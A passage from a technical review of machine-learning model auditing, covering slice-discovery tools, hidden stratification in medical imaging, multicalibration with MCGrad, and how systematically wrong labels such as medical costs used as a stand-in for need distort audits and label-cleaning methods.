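3. *Describe.* The tool looks for phrases whose embeddings fit each cluster.
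4. *Rank.* The auditor sorts the clusters by error rate and inspects the worst.

The examples must be new to the model because deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly. A model's mistakes on that data are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new cases, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out.

Domino's clustering assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden clusters. It looks for the clusters S that make the data most probable, where each example contributes

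Σ over S of P(S) · P(z | S) · P(y | S)^γ · P(ŷ | S)^γ.

Here z is the embedding, y the recorded label and ŷ the model's prediction. The number γ sets how much the errors count relative to the content. At γ = 0 the clusters depend on content alone, so a failing group can go unnoticed inside a larger cluster that the model handles well. At a very high γ the tool only sorts examples by label and prediction, so one cluster contains every missed positive, whatever the images show.

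Other tools reverse the order. *HiBug2* (2025) describes methods that first tag every image with attributes and then search combinations of tags. Their regions are easier to understand, but the results depend on the quality of the tags, and the number of combinations grows fast. With 40 yes-or-no tags, there are 79,040 ways to define a region by the values of three tags.

### Newer tools for images and text

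A description from another model may have little to do with why the audited model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by auditing *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It changes one predicted concept at a time to find which ones most affect the wrong answers. It then clusters the model's errors by these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it. In one cluster from the Waterbirds dataset, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

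Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters contain noisy failures. They rank clusters by a score that rises when the members share a wrong prediction and have similar concepts. Random label flips can also produce a high score. If a clerk records some woodland landbirds as waterbirds, a good model predicts "landbird" for all of them, and they look alike. The model also predicts their concepts correctly, which Konforti and colleagues usually take as a sign of a combination that is rare in training.

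CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so every cluster has an error rate of 100%. To learn how often the model fails on such cases, an auditor also has to find similar examples that the model got right. On Waterbirds, the model correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds over water, one of the two groups that the benchmark counts as failures.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word by an embedding of its context together with the probability that each model gave the word. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks each representation into a few active features, then learns 3,000 features from about 80 million words. For each feature, the tool collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly, and keeps the feature if the models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more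 than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model describes the remaining features, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

The method found, for example, that larger models were better at archaic spelling and that chat-trained models were better at some kinds of dialogue. It also found differences between models with nearly equal average scores. But Tjuatja and Neubig checked the results mainly by reading them, and took the words from the same text used to train the autoencoder. Since the probabilities help determine which words a feature selects, some of the measured difference may come from the selection. Measuring both models on new text that fits each description would show how much.

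In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use an annotator to help find groups of related errors, called slices. Their tool picks errors that may belong together, such as toxic comments about one demographic group that a classifier misjudged, and the annotator says whether they do. On several slices, asking about the cases where the tool was least certain gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available answers. This makes it less work to confirm a pattern, but the annotator judges only whether the errors are alike, not how often the classifier gets similar comments right.

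### Benchmarks with planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a model that did worse on a known slice. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the planted slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had 1% to 30% of their labels wrong. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier tools found it in at most 23%. Domino also produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the settings.

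Some of the settings used simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. This comes close to testing whether a tool can pick out patterned errors among scattered ones. But finding a slice with wrong labels counted as a success, just as finding a neglected group did, so the benchmark does not test whether a tool can tell these causes apart. False alarms also don't lower the score, because it depends only on the cluster that best matches the planted slice. A tool that returns one good cluster and 14 meaningless ones scores the same as a tool that returns only the good one.

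The usual score is the number of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. Konforti and colleagues also measured the share of the whole cluster that belongs to the slice. The table shows both measures for jointly trained concept bottleneck models. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Data set | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
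|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |

More than half of the members of Domino's clusters on MetaShift do not belong to the slice, although the clusters look convincing to someone who inspects ten images. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from leaving out correct predictions. Minority examples are much more common among the errors than in the data as a whole, so even a crude grouping of errors contains many of them.

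Planted slices also tend to be simpler than real failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore introduces a benchmark in which experts marked groups of real errors made by several object detectors and an image segmentation model. This makes the test more realistic, but a tool gets no credit for a real pattern that the experts overlooked.

### How often people's descriptions hold up

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from clusters. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The audited model detected objects, such as trains or broccoli, in everyday photographs. Each participant saw 12 sets of 20 images and, for each set, described a group of images on which the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and the baseline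 sets were random samples of the model's errors.

The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description, checked up to 40 of them by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on the same kind of object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

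| Source of the images | Descriptions that held up | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino's share was significantly higher than the baseline's, but PlaneSpot's was not. Both tools' sets had significantly more matching images than the baseline sets, but the number of matching images did not predict which descriptions were correct. Among the tools' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the tools' descriptions. Three participants described each set from the tools, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of these sets.

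The test of the descriptions was imprecise. With only 15 matching images, a group on which the model does no worse than usual would show a 20-point gap about 6% of the time. A correct description also does not prove excess error. If a participant wrote "broccoli that is mostly hidden", the model may do badly because nobody could recognize the broccoli. That may help explain why a third of the descriptions based on random errors passed the test.

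### Chance, wrong labels and fresh data

Johnson and colleagues suspect that clusters mislead people because the tools favor errors when forming them. Suppose a detector finds broccoli in 70% of all photographs that contain it, and also in 70% of the 400 that show it on pizza, missing it in 120 of them. A tool can build a cluster from 18 of these misses and two successes. Every image in the cluster fits the description "broccoli on pizza", and the detector's accuracy there is 10%, even though it does no worse on pizza than elsewhere.

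A fresh sample of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza would reveal the mistake, because the model's accuracy on them would be about 70%, with a standard error of 3 points. The auditor must choose the photographs by the description alone, including those the model gets right. Testing a few descriptions also requires a smaller allowance for chance than searching thousands of regions. *GH-ESD* describes a tool that works in a similar way, first proposing hypotheses about where a detector fails and then testing them statistically.

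Testing a region on fresh data does not reveal wrong labels if the region's description uses the label. For example, an auditor might describe woodland landbirds that a clerk recorded as waterbirds as a cluster of "waterbirds that look like landbirds". If the same clerk labels a new batch at the same flip rate, a good model's predictions will again differ from the labels of nearly all birds that fit this description. The auditor can avoid this problem by describing the region by its content alone, because the error rate among all woodland landbirds is then just the clerk's flip rate, the same as elsewhere. But if the clerk mislabels these birds more often than others, the error rate stays high in every new batch, and only a second, independent labeler can show that the model was right.

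### Testing on generated images

Rare groups may have too few real examples for a fresh sample, so Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, generate them. Their method, PromptAttack, uses a text-to-image model to create many images of an object for each combination of listed properties, such as color, viewpoint and background. It ranks the combinations by the classifier's loss minus the irreducible loss, which corresponds to excess error. Because nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly, they choose objects and settings for which the correct class should be obvious and treat that loss as zero.

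The number of combinations grows quickly, so the method can test a selection that covers every pair of values. Six properties with five values each give 15,625 combinations, but a selection of 25 can cover every pair. Such a test can still miss a failure that depends on three properties together. In one example, the method found groups of minivan images that one classifier often mistook for snowplows, another for pickups and a third for police vans.

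The label comes from the prompt, so annotators can't introduce errors, but the image generator can draw the wrong object. This is most likely with unusual combinations, which are the focus of the audit. Metzen and colleagues limit the effect by using the median loss across the images, which changes little if a few images are wrong. However, the median also hides partial failures. For example, a classifier that is confidently wrong on 40% of the images and confidently right on the rest has a median loss near zero.

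### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed how a model can perform well on average but fail dangerously on a subgroup. They use the term *hidden stratification* for unlabeled subgroups within a class that affect a model's performance. One model they audited detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87.

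A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. About 80% of the cases had drains, so treated patients dominated the average.

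The researchers also tried to find the subgroup automatically by clustering the model's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of cases in a low-error cluster. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the clusters had nearly equal shares of the subgroups that mattered.

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public version of the same kind of model, CheXNet, on new patients in Germany. One set contained 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down. When the model had to distinguish collapsed lungs without a tube from uncollapsed lungs with one, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the collapse. When only the collapsed lungs had tubes, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88.

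The first comparison is deliberately the hardest, because both groups mislead a model that relies on tubes. A second set, closer to ordinary use, contained 563 X-rays from an emergency unit, taken before any treatment could leave a tube in the picture. On these X-rays the model's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for radiology residents and 0.84 for residents in other specialties. The results on new patients confirmed a weakness that an audit of the original data had found.

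### A gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that models detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, even when the training data were balanced. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to look for the cause. The clusters again pointed to chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women. Among patients without pneumothorax in one data set, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain.

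The researchers then equalized the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, and the gap in AUC was no longer statistically significant. This result is stronger evidence than the clusters alone, although it does not prove that the gap was zero. It also shows that an audit by sex can detect unequal performance without revealing the region that causes it.

The same search suggested a new shortcut in models that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without the condition, 95% of the inspected X-rays in the worst cluster showed cables from a heart monitor, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with the condition, the pattern reversed, with 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. Olesen and colleagues, who are not radiologists, inspected 100 images per cluster. They did not repeat the balancing test for cables, so this remains a hypothesis.

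### Low accuracy without a clear cause

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares slice discovery with the usual audit by recorded attributes. For slice discovery, it uses a version of Domino that ignores the recorded labels when forming clusters. In a set of chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, this method consistently found clusters with an accuracy below 60%, while most clusters were near 90%. No recorded attribute revealed a subgroup with such low accuracy. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that important failures in medical imaging do not always match the attributes developers have recorded.

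Chance is unlikely to explain the clusters' low accuracy, because Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of images, measured accuracy on another and repeated the search with different random starts. It is less clear that the clusters show excess error. In a collection of skin photographs, the worst cluster contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the model's accuracy on it was only 5%. The model must therefore have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

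The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it can group together the images that the model flags as malignant. Malignant lesions are very rare in this collection, so a screening model that misses few of them will raise many false alarms. If about 2% of the lesions in the cluster were malignant, and the model gave each a 2% chance of being malignant with a threshold of 1%, its probabilities would be right but its accuracy would be only about 2%. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the share of malignant lesions in the cluster would show whether the low accuracy came from wrong probabilities.

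### Multicalibration at Meta

Multicalibration makes this comparison in many regions at once. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta has used it on a large scale. They found that many of Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups to protect, so their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the regions itself.

MCGrad trains small decision trees to correct an existing model, using the features and the model's prediction as inputs. Each tree divides the data into regions, such as adults in one country with a predicted probability below 10%. Like the original multicalibration algorithm, MCGrad repeats the process on the corrected predictions. It stops when the average loss on held-out data no longer falls. This took between 20 and 35 rounds on four large census data sets.

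To avoid fitting chance patterns, MCGrad requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the examples in a region to be at least 20, where p is the current prediction for each example. A region where the model predicts 1% therefore needs about 2,000 examples before MCGrad can correct it separately. Where the model predicts 50%, another setting requires at least 160 examples. These limits make false corrections less likely, but they can also leave a small group with a rare outcome without its own correction.

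On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a large collection of automatically generated groups. For a short list of named groups, the reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for a competing method that was given the groups in advance. The starting model was logistic regression, which probably leaves more error to correct than the models companies use.

Meta's engineers then tested MCGrad on 147 models in production. For 27 of them, they ran live A/B tests that split traffic between the existing model and a version with MCGrad. The existing models already used *Platt scaling*, which adjusts all predictions with a single curve. This normally leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it cannot fix errors that affect one region more than another. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, and replaced the existing version of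 each.

The other 120 models ran on a second platform, where the engineers compared test results with and without MCGrad. They later repeated the comparison with 65 models. The table shows the share of models that improved and the median change. PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model finds positive cases without false alarms.

| Measure | 120 models: improved | Median change | 65 models: improved | Median change |
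|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 88.7% | −1.4% | 80.3% | −0.9% |
| PRAUC | 76.7% | +0.3% | 75.4% | +0.1% |
| Overall calibration error | 86% | −54% | 86% | −58% |

Calibration improved greatly for the typical model, while loss and PRAUC changed little. In the worst tenth of models, however, PRAUC fell by at least 2.1% in the first comparison and 4.9% in the second. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and attributed most of them to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations.

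The live tests are strong evidence that the original models had errors that simple rules could predict, and that correcting them was worthwhile. But all the production figures are averages over everyone a model serves, so they do not show which groups benefited or whether the worst-off group did. The rule for stopping also uses average loss, so a round of corrections that helps most people can pass even if it harms a small group.

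## Audits of labels that are wrong in a pattern

Meta's tests of MCGrad, like most audits of real models, compared predictions with the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong in a pattern that a rule can describe, such an audit may report errors in a model that is right or miss them in one that has learned the labels' mistakes.

### Three cases

Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 500 of whom have a disease. One clinic treats 150 of the 500, or 30%. The clinic's records, the model, or both wrongly classify these 150 people as healthy.

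| Case | Sick people recorded as healthy | Sick people predicted healthy | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails on correct labels | 0 | 150 | 15% | 15% |
| The model is right and the labels are wrong | 150 | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| The model has learned the wrong labels | 150 | The same 150 | 0% | 15% |

The first two cases have the same measured error, on the same 150 people. In the third case, an audit against the records finds no errors in any region, because every prediction matches its label. In a mixed case, where the records are wrong about 150 people and the model is wrong about a different 150, the measured error is 30% and the true error is 15%.

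Giving the clinic's patients more weight in training helps if their labels are correct and the model's predictions are wrong. If the model is right and the labels are wrong, the extra weight can teach it the clinic's mistakes. The trainer then sees an improvement because the measured error falls from 15% to zero, even though the true error rises from zero to 15%.

A model learns wrong labels most easily when they are concentrated. Here the clinic mislabels all its sick patients, so a model that has the clinic as an input can reproduce the mistake exactly. If the same 150 wrong labels were scattered among all 500 sick people, 70% of the labels for sick people would still be correct, and a yes-or-no classifier could get everyone right. But a model that fits the records would give each sick person a 70% chance of disease instead of 100%, so a program that admits people above 80% would admit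 none of them.

*KAISEN* (2026) describes a benchmark of simulated patients that introduces some of these causes separately, whereas Domino's benchmark counts finding a neglected group and finding a mislabeled one as the same kind of success. In one setting, the researchers set the labels and then inflate some of the disadvantaged group's clinical measurements, so a model that relies on those measurements makes errors. In another, they flip about 40% of the labels for uninsured patients, compared with about 4% in the control setting, so a model that always gave the true answer would have a measured error of about 40% for the uninsured.

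### Medical costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known field example is an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programs with extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

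The developers wanted to predict who would need care, but trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Costs record spending accurately but are a distorted measure of need. Annual costs were $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as poverty, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients.

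An audit of the scores against costs showed almost no racial gap. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average in the following year and White patients $4,995. An audit against health showed a larger gap. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This matches the third case in the table, because the model had learned the distortion in its labels, even though race was not an input.

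To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same features. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
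| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last, a much larger change than in the other columns. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to a model in advance.

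The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap could be larger than the measured one. Laboratory tests and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed worse health among Black patients at the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

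### Later work on the cost label

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a new audit of this case, comparing two regression models that use the same features but predict different labels, either cost or the number of health conditions. Training on conditions instead of cost narrowed the racial gap in predicted conditions by 0.47 per patient (interval 0.35 to 0.58). The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would have missed. The health model did not show this gap between women and men.

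An auditor may not need the full data to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the tool AEquity on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify which of three candidate labels would reduce the bias most. The auditor still has to supply the alternative labels.

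If cost is the only label available, leaving out some inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*) trained two models to predict costs, using the synthetic version of their data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

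They also prove that, under a linearity condition, leaving out a feature lowers the squared error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the recorded label but negatively correlated with the true outcome. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offenses to acquire the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests and can worsen its forecast of crime. If the label instead differs from the truth only by independent random noise, adding a feature generally improves both forecasts.

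The choice of model depends on the relationship between neighborhood and crime, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels. In a test on 25,918 felony cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true offenses, and which model did better depended on the relationship they assumed.

### Checking labels against a better record

*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) cites earlier work that found an average of 3.4% wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio benchmarks. An average does not show whether the errors cluster. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 examples has 340 wrong labels. If 140 of them fell in a group of 200 examples, 70% of that group's labels would be wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest.

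Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, checked a database of crystal properties that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. They compared 112 values that the pipeline had accepted from three papers with values collected by hand, and found that 30 were defective. They report that such errors cluster by paper, by publication era and by whether the value came from a table, running text or a scanned page. An auditor should therefore include a label's origin among the features that rules can use. In the clinic example, a search over patients' age and sex could miss a pattern that is clear from the clinic's name.

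In medical imaging, *segmentation* models mark which pixels belong to a structure such as a tumor. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares an audit that uses automatically produced labels with one that uses gold-standard labels. The model did worse on younger patients in both audits, but the measured gap was 0.056 with the automatic labels and 0.040 with the gold standard, so the automatic labels exaggerated it by 40%. The paper also finds that training on the biased labels increased the bias.

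### A gap that seems to shrink as it grows

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately created patterned errors in a set of 30,000 face images with outlined facial regions. They shrank the outlines for a share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They scored the trained model by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and labeled shapes divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows how many percentage points the women's score fell below the men's.

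| Women's images with shrunken outlines | Gap against the altered labels | Gap against the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

Between the two rows, the measured gap falls slightly while the true gap triples. As more outlines shrink, the model increasingly reproduces the shrunken outlines, so its predictions agree better with the wrong labels. Choosing the model with the smaller measured gap would therefore mean choosing the one that performs worse for women.

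### Flagging labels that a model confidently rejects

*Confident learning* looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. For ordinary classification, it works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges labels it was trained on.
2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the models give that class among examples recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
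3. Flag an example if the model prefers a different class from the recorded one and gives it a probability at or above that class's threshold.

A single threshold can miss wrong labels in a group that is harder to predict. Suppose a model gives 900 recorded positives from the majority an average probability of 0.9 of being positive, and 100 from a small group an average of 0.6. The common threshold is the average over all 1,000, or 0.87. If a clerk recorded a positive member of the small group as negative, and the model gives that person a 0.7 probability of being positive, the procedure would miss the error with the common threshold but flag it with the group's own threshold of 0.6.

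In 2023, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky proposed *decoupled confident learning*, which fits the procedure separately for each group. Fitting separately also keeps the majority's pattern from overriding a group whose correct labels follow a different pattern. The method requires each example's group membership and enough examples from each group. It also assumes that a group's wrong labels do not form a pattern that the group's own model can learn, and the clinic's mistakes would violate this assumption.

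Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to segmentation by applying it to pixels. Without using the original outlines, the method produced a suspected error rate of about 3% for men at every level of corruption. For women, the rate was 3.1% with no images altered, 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. The method also correctly indicated that the altered outlines were too small. When the researchers altered every woman's image, the signal weakened because the models had learned the errors they were supposed to find.

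A group can have a higher rate of suspected label errors for reasons other than worse labels. In a set of skin photographs, before the researchers changed any labels, the rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The labels for darker skin may be worse, but lesions may also be harder to outline on darker skin, or the model may be causing the difference.

To repair the model, Parikh and colleagues let it learn a separate outlining style for each group, then produced every prediction in the style of a chosen reference group. The true gap fell from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half the women's images were altered, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. Standard fairness methods and noise-resistant losses did not close the gap.

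This repair assumes that the reference group's labels are good. The researchers also tried choosing the reference group automatically, by picking the one with the lower loss early in training. That rule reduced the gap less on the face images, to 4.2 and 16.1 points. It could also pick a group whose images are merely easier, so the researchers recommend expert inspection first.

### Correcting labels from similar people

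Sulaiman and Roy's method builds a graph that links each person to those with the most similar features, with stronger links between closer pairs. To correct the labels, it combines these links with the model's confidence and an incentive for *demographic parity*, which means that the same share of labels are positive in every group.

Using the links assumes that similar people should have similar labels and that most labels in a neighborhood are right. The parity incentive also assumes that unequal shares result from bad labels. That assumption would have been wrong for the patients studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, because Black patients averaged 1.90 active illnesses and White patients 1.20. Equalizing the two groups' shares of high-need labels would have hidden that difference.

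The method also adjusts the links. Sulaiman and Roy say this strengthens links within close-knit clusters and weakens those between them, but their printed formula does not always have that effect. For example, a link of weight 4, with one other link of weight 1 at each end, falls to 3.6 after a step, although it is much stronger than the links next to it. Sulaiman and Roy report a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than an earlier method, especially with many wrong labels, but parity is a poor measure of success if the groups' true rates differ.

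### A small trusted set

A trainer can also pay experts to check a small part of the data. Sulaiman and Roy describe a method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinician reviews the charts of a few patients. The method uses these reviews to learn where the recorded labels tend to be wrong, then reweights the rest of the data.

*Repairing Systematic Outliers by Learning Clean Subspaces in VAEs* (Eduardo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) deals with errors that repeat in a pattern, mainly in corrupted images such as photographs with a watermark. A restrained model tends to ignore random errors because they are unpredictable, but a flexible model can learn a repeated error as easily as any other feature of the data. The method therefore relies on a user to mark some images as clean or corrupted, about ten for each kind of error. The model stores the clean content and the error pattern separately, then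 rebuilds the image from the clean content alone. With 0.25% of the data marked, its repair error was 58% lower than that of the closest competing method.

This approach assumes that clean examples are the majority and that the user can recognize each kind of error. The trusted set must also include examples from the affected region. If the 150 patients from the clinic belong to a data set of 10,000, a random check of 200 patients will include three of them on average, and none about 5% of the time. Checking 20 patients from every clinic would be a better use of the same effort.

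Even one trusted test case can help trace a known failure to wrong training labels. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a developer whose script labeled all five cars in the training data as animals, so the classifier calls a new car an animal. Correcting any one of these labels doesn't change the prediction, because the other four are still wrong. The paper's tool therefore considers many alternative labelings and scores each training example by how often changing its label would change the prediction. The developer can start this search only because they know the new image shows a car. If the same script had labeled the test set, the prediction would have counted as correct.

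### Annotators who share a bias

Repeated labels can show whether answers vary at random, as described earlier, but agreement does not prove that they are correct. Suppose three annotators each miss 30% of a group's positives. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

If 15 annotators each miss 30% of the people they should identify, and their errors are independent, their majority vote misses about 5%. But if they all follow the same misleading instruction and miss the same people, the vote still misses 30%, and adding annotators doesn't help. They also agree perfectly, so their disagreement rate shows no label noise.

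*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) makes the same point about classifiers that vote on which labels are wrong. If the classifiers all err on the same examples, the vote is no better than a single classifier. The paper also warns that high accuracy on a test set labeled the same way as the training data may show only that a model has learned the labeling errors well.

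Annotators' mistakes must therefore have independent causes. Two people who read the same billing record can both repeat its omissions. A blood test is a better check on that record because it does not depend on what the patient's care cost.

### When wrong labels are the majority

Suppose a clinic's patients look identical in the data, and the clinic records 60% of them as healthy and 40% as sick. They may all be sick, with 60% of the labels wrong, or all healthy, with 40% wrong. Or every label may be correct, and the patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded. All three explanations produce the same data, so no calculation on the data alone can determine which is true.

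A statistical method can only decide which labels are correct by adding an assumption, usually that the majority is right. Suppose every patient in a group is sick, but only 40% are labeled sick. A majority vote would change those correct labels and make every label wrong.

Manoj and colleagues reach the same conclusion about scientific data, where later papers may copy a wrong value until it outnumbers the right one. They argue that only physics or provenance can then expose the error. For example, a crystal's symmetry requires some of its coefficients to be zero, so a nonzero value is wrong however many papers report it. Provenance helps because ten papers that quote one measurement count as one source. In a test on two well-measured crystals, equations linking different properties detected eight of ten realistic errors. Few constraints this strict apply to hospital or lending data, so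 auditors there depend more on separate measurements, such as the laboratory tests in the study of health costs.

### Whether cleaning removes minority examples more often

Automatic cleaning can harm a minority even when most labels are right, because a correct label that contradicts the general pattern looks like a mistake. Brodley and Friedl call such cases exceptions. They train several classifiers on part of the data and test them on the rest. A majority filter discards an example when more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a consensus filter discards it only when all of them do.

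With three classifiers that each independently reject 20% of correct labels, the majority filter discards 10.4% of correct examples and the consensus filter discards 0.8%. But the consensus filter also keeps more wrong labels. If each classifier accepts 20% of the wrong labels, the majority filter keeps 10.4% of them and the consensus filter keeps 48.8%.

Neither filter protects a group that all the classifiers misclassify, because the classifiers' mistakes are then not independent. Both would discard the correct label of every misclassified member, as in the earlier example with 750 apparent errors. Brodley and Friedl found that filtering improved accuracy on data with up to 30% wrong labels, but average accuracy can improve even when a group loses correct labels in this way.

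There is little direct evidence on this point. In the experiment by Chibane and colleagues described earlier, an uncalibrated detector flagged every example in the smaller class. Adebayo and colleagues found that noise-aware training protected a majority's calibration better than a minority's. Both results suggest greater harm to minorities, but the first concerns classes in an artificial data set, and the second does not include a count of discarded examples.

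Auditors could easily count removed labels if cleaning tools kept them. Manoj and colleagues' pipeline holds or rejects suspect values and records a reason for each, so that people can reverse the decision. With a similar log for a data set about people, an auditor could compare removal rates between groups, then have an independent expert check a sample of the removed labels from each group.
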